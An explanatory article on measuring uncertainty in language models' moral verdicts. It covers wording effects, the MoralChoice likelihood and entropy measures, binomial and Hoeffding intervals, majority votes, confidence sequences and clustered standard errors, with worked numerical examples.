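# Uncertainty Quantification for Language Model Value Judgements

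## What is measured when a language model is asked for a value judgement?

A large language model is a program that takes in a text, assigns a probability to each possible continuation, and produces a reply by drawing at random from those probabilities. Researchers often ask such models for value judgements, such as whether an act is wrong, which of two outcomes is better, how harmful a message is, or how good an essay is. Many studies treat the answers as measurements. Some use them to measure the model itself (whether it tends to favour honesty over kindness, for example), and others use the model as a cheap replacement for human raters.

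Uncertainty quantification is the part of statistics that supplies the error bounds measurements need. It attaches a range to an estimate, along with a probability that the range contains the quantity of interest. That quantity is harder to specify for a language model's value judgement than for a weight or a temperature.

In one scenario from MoralChoice, a 2023 survey built for language models, your mother is terminally ill and in constant pain, and she asks you to help her end her life. Suppose a researcher asks a model ten times, in a new conversation each time, to choose A (refuse) or B (assist), and nine of the ten answers are A. The researcher then rewrites the question: do you prefer refusing over assisting, yes or no? This time only four of the ten answers favour refusing. These counts are made up, but *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) found, in tests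 of ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that answers do shift with the form of the question.

One could report the model's judgement about the dying mother as "refuse", based on the first ten answers, as "assist", based on the last ten, or as "refuse, with a probability of about 13 in 20". All three are reasonable estimates of different things.

### Five targets

A researcher who writes "the model's judgement" may have any of five quantities in mind.

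The narrowest quantity is the verdict probability, which is the probability that a given model with fixed settings answers "refuse" to a fixed prompt. The prompt is the full text that the researcher sends, which includes one scenario in one wording, the order and labels of the options, and any surrounding instructions. In the example, the verdict probability is perhaps near 0.9 for the A/B prompt and near 0.4 for the yes/no prompt, though ten answers are too few to estimate either number precisely.

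Most people who study the morality of language models want to know how the model responds to the scenario, whatever the wording, and care little about the letter A itself. The natural quantity for them to measure is the wording-averaged probability, which is the verdict probability averaged over a stated set of wordings. If the set contains only the two wordings above, weighted equally, the average is about 0.65.

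A claim such as "this model usually sides with the moral rule" goes further, since it concerns an average over a population of scenarios. The researcher is sampling scenarios, so asking about the same dying mother a million times adds almost no evidence for the claim. Huang's study collected 1.35 million answers to only twenty dilemmas. The repeated answers made the estimate for each dilemma stable but did not add dilemmas, so Huang computed the error bounds by resampling dilemmas, of which there were at most eighteen in any comparison.

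Someone who asks a chatbot for advice receives one reply, so the next answer is the quantity that matters to them. Unlike the averages, it is a single event that has not happened yet. Even a researcher who knew that the verdict probability was exactly 0.7 could not know which answer would come next.

Finally, the target may lie outside the model altogether. When a model's score stands in for a human rating, the quantity of interest is the rating that a person would give, and the model's answers are only a means of predicting it. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, put 20 moral scenarios to 132 people and sorted the pooled human preference on each scenario into one of three classes: for breaking the rule, for keeping it, or ambiguous. They sorted the models' preferences in the same way. Among the best-aligned models of six providers, the model's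 class matched the human one in 35% to 65% of scenarios. Each of those models could have had a perfectly known verdict probability and still have missed the human answer about half the time. (People also disagree with each other, so "the human rating" needs a definition of its own.)

Published intervals usually cover only one of these targets, and careful authors state which. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, distinguishes variation due to the choice of items, repeated runs and prompt wording. Its 95% intervals come from a bootstrap, which redraws items at random from the existing set, here 2,000 times, and records how much the score changes. They therefore reflect the choice of items. The benchmark reports variation between runs as a rate of agreement and does not vary the wording. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of how reliably models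 answer, warns that its intervals do not extend to other models, datasets or families of prompts. Neither set of intervals bounds how much rewording a prompt might change the results.

### MoralChoice and its measures

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, gave the verdict probability and the wording-averaged probability an exact mathematical form, and later studies have reused it. They start from an awkward fact. A model produces strings of text, and the researcher wants to know about actions. "A", "(A)" and "I refuse to assist" are different strings with one meaning. Let $x$ be a scenario, $a$ one of its actions, $\theta$ the particular model, and $c(a)$ the set of all strings that express a preference for $a$. The action likelihood adds up their probabilities:

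$$p_\theta(a \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c(a)} p_\theta(s \mid x)$$

This is the verdict probability for a single wording. Nobody can compute the sum directly, because there are too many strings and many companies do not reveal the probabilities. Scherrer and colleagues instead sampled several answers, used a rule-based program to match each one to an action, and took the share that matched $a$ as their estimate.

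To deal with wording, they let $z$ stand for a way of rewriting the question that keeps its meaning, and $\mathcal{Z}$ for the set of such rewritings. The marginal action likelihood is then

$$p_\theta(a \mid \mathcal{Z}(x)) = \sum_{z \in \mathcal{Z}} p_\theta(a \mid z(x))\, p(z)$$

which is the wording-averaged probability. The term $p(z)$ is the weight on each wording, and it deserves more attention than it usually gets. Scherrer and colleagues point out that a natural choice of weights would require a model of how typical users phrase their questions. Lacking one, the analyst has to choose, and different choices can lead to different conclusions. They themselves gave every wording the same weight.

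In the opening example, the choice of weights changes which answer is more likely. With equal weights, the probability of "refuse" is 0.65. If nine users in ten ask the yes/no question and the weights reflect this, the probability falls to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.45. The model's behaviour is the same in both cases, and more answers from it could not settle which figure is correct, because $p(z)$ describes the people who ask, or the purpose of the study. A study that reports a wording-averaged probability without stating the weights has not fully defined what it measured.

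Scherrer and colleagues also wanted to know how decided a model is. For that they used entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

$$H_\theta[A \mid x] = -\sum_{a \in A} p_\theta(a \mid x) \log p_\theta(a \mid x)$$

Here $A$ is the set of available actions. With two actions and logarithms to base 2, this action entropy is 0 when the model always gives the same verdict, about 0.7 when its verdicts split 80/20, and 1 when they split evenly. The marginal action entropy is given by the same formula, using probabilities averaged over wordings.

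A high marginal entropy can have two quite different causes, and a further measure, question-form consistency, helps to tell them apart:

$$\Delta(p_\theta; \mathcal{Z}(x)) = 1 - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Z}|} \sum_{z \in \mathcal{Z}} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(A \mid z(x)) \,\|\, \bar{p}\big)$$

Here $\bar{p}$ is the plain average of the probabilities across wordings, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is zero when they are the same. A consistency of 1 means that the wording makes no difference.

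Suppose two imaginary models are each tested on two equally weighted wordings of a question. The first answers "refuse" half the time in both wordings, while the second does so 95% of the time in one wording and 5% in the other. Both have a wording-averaged probability of 0.5 and a marginal entropy of 1, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second about 0.29. Under equal weights, marginal entropy exactly equals the average entropy within each wording plus 1 minus the consistency. All of the first model's entropy therefore arises within the wordings, while about 0.71 of the second's arises between them. Scherrer and colleagues concede that a model like the second, confident in each wording but inconsistent across wordings, is hard to interpret.

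They applied these measures to 28 models. Each scenario in the survey consists of a short context and two possible actions, and is based on ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill" and "do not break your promises". The survey has 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, in which one action is clearly better (a driver can stop for a pedestrian or run the pedestrian over), and 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, including the dying mother, in which neither is. The researchers used three question templates: choose A or B, repeat the preferred action word for word, or answer yes or no to a stated preference. Each template presented the actions in both orders, which made six wordings. The researchers drew ten answers per wording for the high-ambiguity scenarios and five for the others, asking every question in a fresh context. They ran the models at temperature 1, which samples from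 a model's probabilities without sharpening or flattening them.

Most of the 28 models picked the commonsense action in the low-ambiguity scenarios and were uncertain in the high-ambiguity ones. Seven, nearly all of them large commercial systems, had clear preferences even in the high-ambiguity scenarios, with an average marginal entropy of about 0.7. Four of those seven (OpenAI's GPT-4, two versions of Anthropic's Claude and Google's PaLM 2) agreed closely, with every pairwise correlation between their marginal action likelihoods at least 0.75. In the scenario about the dying mother, all four gave "refuse" a probability of 75% or more. Scherrer and colleagues suspected that training on human preferences had produced this agreement, but they did not test it.

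These results describe models that are now out of date. Sauter and Schirmer applied the marginal action likelihood to 22 later models, using 302 of the high-ambiguity scenarios and 60 answers to each. In 19 of the 22, the median probability of breaking the rule was below one half, and for most providers the newer releases kept to the rules more firmly than the older ones. The widespread uncertainty of 2023 had largely disappeared.

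### Two kinds of interval

An estimate of any of the five targets comes from a limited number of observations, so it needs a range around it. The kind of range depends on whether the target is a fixed quantity or something still to be observed.

A confidence interval is a range built to contain a fixed unknown quantity with a stated probability. If a model answers "refuse" in 70 of 100 responses to one prompt, a standard 95% confidence interval for the verdict probability runs from about 60% to 79%. The 95% describes the method, so if many researchers each collected 100 answers and computed an interval this way, on average at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true probability. Confidence intervals suit the verdict probability, the wording-averaged probability and the average over a population of scenarios.

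A prediction interval is a range built to contain a future observation with a stated probability. When the possible observations are categories, the range becomes a prediction set. Prediction intervals and sets suit the next answer and the human rating. Collecting more answers makes the estimate of the verdict probability more precise, but it doesn't make the model less random. With 7,000 refusals in 10,000 answers, the confidence interval for the probability of refusal shrinks to roughly 69% to 71%, but the 90% prediction set for the next answer must still contain both "refuse" and "assist", because "refuse" alone would be right only about 70% of the time.

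Coverage is the probability that an interval or set contains its target. For predictions, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a textbook on a family of methods for building prediction sets, write the usual aim as

$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

Here $X_{n+1}$ is what the researcher knows about a new case (for instance, the scenario and the model's score), and $Y_{n+1}$ is the outcome to predict (for instance, a person's rating). $C$ is the rule that produces the interval or set from $n$ earlier cases, and $\alpha$ is the tolerated error rate, so $\alpha = 0.1$ means 90% coverage. This coverage is marginal, meaning that it is averaged over new cases and over the data used to build the rule. If 1,000 new scenarios receive 90% intervals, about 900 of the intervals should contain the human rating. Those 900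 could include 776 of the intervals for 800 everyday scenarios but only 124 of the intervals for 200 difficult ones.

### What "distribution-free" leaves in place

Many textbook intervals assume that the data follow a particular shape, most often the bell curve. Ratings from a language model rarely have such a shape. They may cluster at the ends of the scale or take only three or four different values. A distribution-free interval is valid whatever the shape of the data. Despite its name, it still depends on an assumption about how the data were sampled.

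Suppose a researcher has compared a model's harm ratings with human ones on nine scenarios and recorded the nine errors. If these errors and the error on a new, tenth scenario are equally likely to occur in any order, the tenth has at most a 1 in 10 chance of being larger than all the others. The largest of the nine past errors is therefore an upper bound on the new one, with a probability of at least 90%. This holds for any distribution of errors, however good or bad the model is. But the 90% has no basis if the assumption about order fails, for example because someone picked the tenth scenario for being unusually hard.

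The most familiar assumption that ensures this is that the observations are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each comes from the same distribution and none carries information about the others. The standard example is repeated answers from an unchanged model to the same prompt, each in a new conversation. Ten answers given one after another in the same conversation are not i.i.d., because each answer becomes part of the text that the model receives next.

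Distribution-free prediction can work under a weaker assumption, exchangeability. Angelopoulos and colleagues call observations $Z_1, \ldots, Z_n$ exchangeable if every reordering of them has the same joint distribution as the original order. Independent and identically distributed observations are always exchangeable, but exchangeable observations can be dependent. If we draw 50 scenarios at random without replacement from the 680 high-ambiguity ones, the draws are dependent because no scenario can come up twice, but every order is equally likely. The textbook also gives an example with two observations, each of which is 0 or 1. The pairs (0,0) and (1,1) have probability 1/8 each, and (0,1) and (1,0) have probability 3/8 each. The observations are exchangeable because swapping them leaves these probabilities unchanged. They are dependent because a 0 in first place lowers the chance of a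 0 in second place from 1/2 to 1/4.

The twenty answers about the dying mother fail the test because reordering them changes their joint distribution. The first ten came from the A/B wording and the last ten from the yes/no wording, so an answer near the front is much more likely to be "refuse" than one near the back. An error bound calculated from the A/B answers is therefore not guaranteed to hold for the yes/no answers. The scenarios raise a similar worry because they are not a random sample of the moral questions people bring to chatbots. GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model wrote most of the MoralChoice scenarios, and the researchers then filtered them by hand. Scherrer and colleagues list the scenarios' lack of diversity as a limitation, and a distribution-free method would not fix it.

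### Measuring a value, and getting it right

Even with a suitable sample, a narrow interval doesn't show that the question measures a value. In the low-ambiguity half of MoralChoice, which includes questions such as whether to run down pedestrians, three small OpenAI models had high marginal entropy, but their answers to any one wording varied little. When Scherrer and colleagues read the answers, they traced the inconsistency to the order of the options and to differences between templates. With enough answers to one prompt, a researcher could have put a very tight confidence interval around such a model's verdict probability, but that probability would have reflected the order of the options rather than a value.

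The treatment of missing answers raises the same problem less visibly. Some models declined to take a side, so Scherrer and colleagues instructed the models not to begin replies with "As an AI language model" and dropped the remaining invalid answers. When a model gave no valid answer to a scenario in a particular question template, they entered a likelihood of 0.5. This convention is defensible, but it means that a model that never answers can receive the same score as one that is evenly divided, and that the score's apparent precision may come from the analyst.

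Agreement between a model's answers to many different wordings of a question is better evidence that there is something stable to measure. As Huang states, it is not evidence of moral understanding.

The other open question is whether the verdict is right. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) classes MoralChoice as a test of moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, rather than moral competence, which is the capacity to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. The distinction comes from Haas and colleagues, who warned in 2026 that a model may imitate moral reasoning without having any stable commitments, which they called the "facsimile problem". In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues also object that existing tests concentrate on predicting verdicts. They prefer to test whether a model can identify the morally relevant features of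 a case, weigh them, attach reasons to them, reach a coherent judgement and notice when information is missing.

Comparing a model's answers with people's does not close this gap. *Position* (2026), a review of how researchers evaluate moral reasoning in AI, distinguishes whether a model's outputs reflect human values from whether it applies moral principles correctly, and observes that a model may do well on the first and badly on the second. A prediction interval for human ratings predicts only how people would rate the scenario. If the raters share a mistake, a good interval will contain their mistaken rating as reliably as it would a correct one.

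## How closely do repeated answers to one prompt fix the model's judgement?

Suppose a researcher asks a model whether an act is wrong, sending the same prompt in 20 separate conversations, and gets the answer "wrong" 17 times. The natural estimate of the verdict probability is 17/20, or 0.85, but another 20 answers would probably give a slightly different figure.

Samples this small are common. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), a study of how models respond to persuasion about moral dilemmas, used 20 answers per dilemma for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose output probabilities are not available. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of healthcare decisions, put each question to 19 model configurations ten times per condition. Depending on the question, the median model gave its most common rating 63% to 84% of the time. (A model choosing at random among five ratings would average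 about 38% over ten answers, because the measure counts whichever rating came up most.) When *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) ran four models three times on the same everyday conflicts, the models gave inconsistent answers across runs in 4% to 13% of cases.

### The Hoeffding interval

Let $p$ be the verdict probability for "wrong" and $\hat{p}$ the share of "wrong" among $n$ answers. Each answer counts as 1 if it is "wrong" and 0 otherwise, including when the model refuses to answer. The statistician Wassily Hoeffding showed in 1963 how to bound the gap between $\hat{p}$ and $p$ using only the facts that the answers are independent and that each number lies between 0 and 1. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) set out the three-step argument in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*.

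The first ingredient is an inequality that Hoeffding proved for any random number $X$ between 0 and 1 with mean $p$, and for any $\lambda$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda(X-p)}\big] \le e^{\lambda^2/8}$$

Because the answers are independent, the averages multiply, so the same expression for the sum of all $n$ deviations has an average of at most $e^{n\lambda^2/8}$. Next comes Markov's inequality: a quantity that is never negative and averages at most $c$ has a probability of at most $c/k$ of reaching $k$. It follows that, for any positive $\lambda$ and $t$,

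$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{p} - p \ge t) \le e^{n\lambda^2/8 - n\lambda t}$$

Finally, we can pick the $\lambda$ that makes the right-hand side smallest, which is $4t$, and the bound becomes $e^{-2nt^2}$. The same bound holds for an estimate that is too low by $t$, so the chance of an error of at least $t$ in either direction is at most $2e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this equal to the tolerated error rate $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives the half-width of the interval:

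$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 20 answers and $\delta = 0.05$, the half-width is 0.30, so the interval is 0.85 ± 0.30, or 0.55 to 1 after cutting off impossible values above 1. Narrowing the interval to ±0.1 takes 185 answers. Because the half-width is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, narrowing it to ±0.05 takes about four times as many, 738.

The formula also works for ratings, once the researcher rescales them to run from 0 to 1. Its main weakness is that the interval does not shrink when the ratings vary little, because Hoeffding's bound has to hold for the most variable data possible. On a scale from 1 to 10, which spans nine points, 20 ratings give a half-width of 2.7 points, even if every rating was a 7 or an 8. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas built intervals that do shrink for such data, and theirs were much narrower than Hoeffding's in simulations.

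### An exact interval for yes-or-no verdicts

Because each verdict is either "wrong" or not, the number of "wrong" answers must follow the binomial distribution if the answers are independent and $p$ stays fixed, just like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin. Thulin (2013) remarks in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* that it is unusual to be this sure that a statistical model describes the data accurately.

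The Clopper–Pearson interval uses that fact. It contains every value of $p$ under which the observed count would not be surprisingly high or surprisingly low. For $x$ "wrong" answers out of $n$, the lower end $p_L$ is the value at which a count of $x$ or more has a probability of exactly $\delta/2$:

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{count} \ge x \mid p = p_L) = \frac{\delta}{2}$$

The upper end is the value at which a count of $x$ or fewer has that probability. For 17 out of 20, the 95% interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.97, much narrower than Hoeffding's. Standard statistical software computes it with one line of code.

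Most published error bars come from a simpler formula, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which relies on a bell-curve approximation. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) showed that this formula can fail badly with small samples. The interval has no width when all the answers agree, because the estimated standard error is zero, and it can extend past 1 when nearly all agree. Even with 100 observations, the nominal 95% intervals in their simulations contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which uses a different approximation, or a Bayesian interval.

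| Method | 17 "wrong" in 20 | 20 "wrong" in 20 | Is 95% coverage guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.69 to 1.01 | 1 to 1 | No |
| Wilson | 0.64 to 0.95 | 0.84 to 1 | No, but usually close |
| Hoeffding | 0.55 to 1 | 0.70 to 1 | Yes |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.62 to 0.97 | 0.83 to 1 | Yes |

The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least its stated coverage, but because counts are whole numbers, it usually covers the true value more often than stated, and statisticians often call it too conservative. Thulin showed that it is longer than the Wilson interval by about $1/n$ on average, which matters at 20 answers but hardly at all at 500. Thulin's sample-size formula gives about 106 answers for a Clopper–Pearson interval with an average total width of 0.2 if $p$ is 0.5, and only about 28 if $p$ is 0.95. Hoeffding's formula gives 185 in both cases. There is little reason to use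 Hoeffding's interval for a single yes-or-no verdict, except that its width can be calculated by hand before collecting any data.

In the made-up example of the dying mother, ten answers to each wording give only a rough estimate of the verdict probability. Nine refusals in ten give a Clopper–Pearson interval of about 0.55 to 1.00, and four in ten give 0.12 to 0.74. Both intervals contain 0.65, so these counts alone don't rule out the same verdict probability for both wordings.

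### Verdicts that never appear

If a researcher asks a model 50 times whether some atrocity is acceptable and never gets a "yes", the estimated probability of "yes" is zero, but the true probability may be higher. If the model answers "yes" with probability $p$, the chance of getting no "yes" in 50 answers is $(1-p)^{50}$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.058, so 0.058 is the one-sided 95% upper bound. Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser one-sided bound of 0.17. For $n$ answers without a "yes", the 95% bound is about $3/n$, so showing with 95% confidence that the model says "yes" less than once in a thousand answers takes about 3,000 answers without a single "yes".

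When an event is rare, a few dozen answers contain little information about how rare it is. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, sampled replies to one fixed prompt and used 99% Clopper–Pearson intervals to bound the probability of a harmful reply. At a temperature of 0.7 they saw no harmful replies, so the lower bound was zero and could not distinguish a model that is rarely harmful from one that never is. At a temperature of 1 they saw four, and the bounds jumped instead of settling smoothly. A different interval formula would not help much. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) compared the Clopper–Pearson, Wilson and two other intervals, measuring precision relative to the size of the probability, and found that all four performed about equally well for a given sample size.

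### Claims about many scenarios at once

A researcher who computes a separate 95% interval for each of the 680 high-ambiguity scenarios in MoralChoice can expect about 34 of the intervals (5%) to miss the true value, without knowing which ones. This does little harm unless someone looks at individual scenarios. The harm is large if the researcher picks out the most shocking verdicts to report, because an unlucky sample can make a verdict look shocking.

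The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction. The probability that at least one interval is wrong is at most the sum of the individual error rates. If each of the 680 intervals has an error rate of 0.05/680, the probability that all of them are correct is at least 95%, whether or not the scenarios are related. In Hoeffding's formula, $\ln(2/\delta)$ rises from 3.7 to 10.2, so the number of answers needed for ±0.1 rises from 185 to about 511 per prompt. The increase is less than threefold because the number of answers depends only on the logarithm of the error rate.

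The correction affects small samples more, such as MoralChoice's ten answers per wording. Ten identical answers give an ordinary 95% Clopper–Pearson interval with a lower end of 0.69, which is enough to conclude that the model usually gives that verdict. The correction reduces the lower end to 0.36. To claim for all 680 scenarios at once that the model gives any unanimous verdict more than half the time, one needs 15 answers per prompt. A single claim about the average over the scenarios needs a different calculation, without the correction.

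### How many answers a majority vote needs

Many researchers want to know only which verdict the model favours, not its probability, so they take a majority vote. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured how reliable such votes are when a model judges the quality of text. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared pairs of responses to 29 tasks in ten categories, including two on ethics. Each model judged each pair 50 times at the default temperature of 1, answering A, B or tie. The pairs were deliberately close in quality, which makes this a hard test.

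Yagubyan defines the flip rate as the share of the 50 verdicts that differ from the most common one. It averaged 13.6%, but few tasks were close to that average. The median was 4% for one model and 6% for the other, and about three in ten tasks had no flips. Eight of the 29 tasks had a flip rate above 20% for each model, and one reached 56%, which is possible because there were three options. On the two ethics tasks, GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict every time, while GPT-4.1-mini had flip rates of 16% and 38%.

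To find out how many trials a vote needs, Yagubyan repeatedly drew smaller samples from the 50 verdicts and checked whether their majority matched the majority of all 50. A single verdict matched 86.6% of the time. Three trials were enough for 90% on average, and 11 for 95%. For the 15 tasks with an average flip rate of at least 10%, a vote needed 15 trials to reach 90%, and even 50 trials did not reach 95%. (The abstract recommends 15 trials for high-variance questions right after giving a 95% figure for the average, but those 15 trials buy only 90%.)

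These numbers come from two older models from one company. Yagubyan also randomised which response came first, so the 50 trials were not strictly repetitions of one prompt, and some of the flips may come from the order of the responses. The benchmark for a correct vote, the majority of the 50 answers, is unreliable on close questions. If a model favours one of two verdicts with a probability of 0.52, a 50-answer majority favours the other verdict about one time in three.

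The binomial distribution explains why a few tasks need so many repeated answers. If the model gives one of two verdicts with probability 0.9, a majority vote of three answers picks that verdict 97% of the time. At 0.6, it takes about 65 answers to reach 95%, and at 0.52, about 1,700. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the probability's distance from one half, so no fixed number of trials suits every scenario, and the researcher does not know that distance before starting.

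### Stopping when the result looks clear

If a researcher keeps asking until the answer looks clear and then stops, none of the intervals described so far is valid, because each requires $n$ to be chosen without looking at the answers.

Suppose a model is evenly split, with a verdict probability of exactly 0.5. A researcher collects ten answers and computes a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval. If it excludes 0.5, the researcher announces that the model has a preference. Otherwise, the researcher adds ten more answers and checks again, repeating this until the interval excludes 0.5. The chance of a false announcement is 2.1% at the first check, but rises to 5.4% by the second and 7.7% by the third, although each interval taken alone is wrong less than 5% of the time. The chance rises because each check is another opportunity for a lucky streak, which the researcher then stops and reports. With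 no limit on the number of checks, a false announcement is certain eventually. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, warns that repeated prompting invites this problem.

One solution is to fix the number of answers in advance and stick to it. The other is a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, built so that all of them contain the true value at once with the stated probability:

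$$\mathbb{P}(p \in C_n \text{ for every } n \ge 1) \ge 1 - \delta$$

The researcher can then check the interval after every answer and stop for any reason, because all the intervals in the series, including the one reported, probably contain the true value.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas explain the construction as a betting game. To test whether $p$ could be 0.5, a bettor starts with one unit of money and stakes half of their current money on "wrong" before each answer. Each "wrong" multiplies the money by 1.5, and any other answer multiplies it by 0.5. If $p$ is 0.5, the game is fair and the money does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units, even in an endless game, to 1 in 20. Reaching 20 units is therefore good evidence against 0.5. Nine "wrong" answers in ten bring the money to 19.2 units, and 17 in 20 bring it to 123. Playing a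 similar game against every possible value of $p$, and keeping the values for which the money has not reached 20 units, gives the confidence sequence. Hoeffding's argument is closely related, but it uses Markov's inequality, which covers only one moment chosen in advance.

This freedom costs width. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give a simple formula which, scaled to yes-or-no answers, has a half-width of

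$$0.85\sqrt{\frac{\ln\ln(2n) + 0.72\ln(10.4/\delta)}{n}}$$

At 95% confidence, the margin is ±0.43 after 20 answers, ±0.15 after 185 and ±0.1 after about 416. For practical use, Howard and colleagues recommend other versions, which need numerical computation. One of these is at most twice as wide as the ordinary standard-error interval over a very wide range of sample sizes.

Sampling can stop much sooner if the question is only which answer the model gives most often. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of betting to certify that a particular answer is the model's most common one, even when the possible answers are not known beforehand. The procedure stops once that answer is convincingly ahead of the runner-up and more probable than any answer that has not yet appeared. On emergency-room cases, where the open model Qwen3-30B usually gives the same answer each time,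 it certified the most common answer at least 98% of the time, after about 12 samples on average. The researcher has to name the answer before sampling begins, because certifying an answer chosen for being in the lead would need a further correction.

### Temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero is a cheaper way to get consistent verdicts. The model then chooses the most probable next word or word fragment at every step, so in principle the same prompt always produces the same answer. When Yagubyan repeated the comparisons at temperature zero, with ten trials per task, the average flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to small numerical differences in how the company's servers process requests, but the random order of the responses could also have caused some of them.

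When repeated answers at temperature zero are identical, there is no sampling noise to put an interval around. But setting the temperature to zero also changes the quantity being measured, because it hides how evenly the model's answers were split. A model that outputs "wrong" with probability 0.51 at temperature 1 and one that outputs it with probability 0.99 will both output it every time at temperature zero, at least if the verdict is a single word.

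Repeating a prompt does not reduce uncertainty about wording. In a separate test on ten tasks, Yagubyan gave both models two judging prompts that asked for the same decision in different words, with 20 trials for each. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 comparisons, although some of those changes may be noise on tasks where the verdicts were nearly even. If the first counts about the dying mother were close to the true probabilities, the model at temperature zero would always refuse in the A/B wording and always assist in the yes/no wording, however many times each prompt was repeated.

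## How can an average judgement over many scenarios and wordings be bounded?

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a model's answers follow the moral rule across a large population of scenarios. The researcher draws 50 scenarios at random, sends each one to the model 20 times in separate conversations, and computes the share of the 1,000 answers that follow the rule. The valid 95% margin from Hoeffding's formula is ±0.19, which uses the number of scenarios, $n = 50$. Using the number of answers, $n = 1{,}000$, gives ±0.043, which is far too narrow.

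The formula requires independent observations, and these answers are not independent. If the first answer about the dying mother is "refuse", the next nineteen are more likely to be "refuse", because the model probably tends to give that answer in this scenario. Those nineteen answers help to estimate how strong the tendency is, but they contain no information about the other dilemmas the researcher might have drawn.

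The researcher can solve this by averaging the 20 answers to each scenario and treating the 50 averages as the data. Each average lies between 0 and 1, and the averages are independent because the researcher drew the scenarios independently. Hoeffding's formula with $n = 50$ then gives ±0.19. Asking each question more often does not narrow this interval. A margin of ±0.043 requires 1,000 scenarios, but only one answer to each.

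Hoeffding's formula allows for the worst case, so it doesn't show how much the repeated answers are really worth. That depends on $\rho$, the correlation between two answers to the same scenario. The variance of a sum of $m$ answers consists of their $m$ separate variances plus $m(m-1)$ covariances, each of which is $\rho$ times the variance of one answer. Compared with independent answers, the variance is therefore larger by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect:

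$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

For yes-or-no verdicts, $\rho$ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between scenarios. It is 0 if every scenario has the same verdict probability, and 1 if the model never changes its answer to a given scenario but answers differently across scenarios. A model that follows the rule 85% of the time in half the scenarios and 15% of the time in the rest has a $\rho$ of about 0.5. With $m = 20$, the design effect is then 10.5, and the 1,000 answers give about as much precision as 95 independent ones. The interval of ±0.043 would then contain the true average only about 60% of the time.

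Further repetition would add little information. With 50 scenarios and $\rho = 0.5$, four answers per scenario give as much information as 80 independent answers, and more repetitions could never raise that number above 100.

### Clustered standard errors

Much of the current practice in language model testing goes back to Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, written at Anthropic. Miller treats the questions in a test as random draws from a large, unseen "super-population" of questions. If a researcher asks $n$ questions $m$ times each, the variance of the average score is

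$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{m}\right)$$

where $x$ is the model's long-run average score on a question and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single answer around it. Repeated answers reduce only the second term. If verdict probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first term is 1/12 and the second is 1/6 for a single answer. Asking twice then cuts the variance by a third and asking four times cuts it by half, but even endless repetition would cut it by only two thirds.

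For scores that come in groups, Miller recommends the clustered standard error, a technique from the social sciences:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_c \sum_i \sum_{j \ne i} (s_{i,c} - \bar{s})(s_{j,c} - \bar{s})}$$

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, $N$ is the total number of scores, $\bar{s}$ is their average, and $s_{i,c}$ is score $i$ in cluster $c$. The sum runs over every pair of scores from the same cluster. If scores in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the scores are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

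Miller computed clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10 times as large. MGSM is the closest of the three to a moral survey with several wordings, because it asks each of 250 mathematics problems in ten languages. Its ratio was 1.88, which implies a design effect of about 3.5, so the 2,500 scores gave as much information as roughly 700 independent ones.

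Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove noise in the answers, because this can move the noise into the variance between scenarios, which repeating the same question doesn't reduce. If verdict probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a temperature of zero rounds each of them to 0 or 1, which triples the variance between scenarios from 1/12 to 1/4. If they are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the rounding also changes the average itself, from 2/3 to 3/4. When the verdict is a single word and the company reveals the model's probabilities, it is better to read the verdict probability directly.

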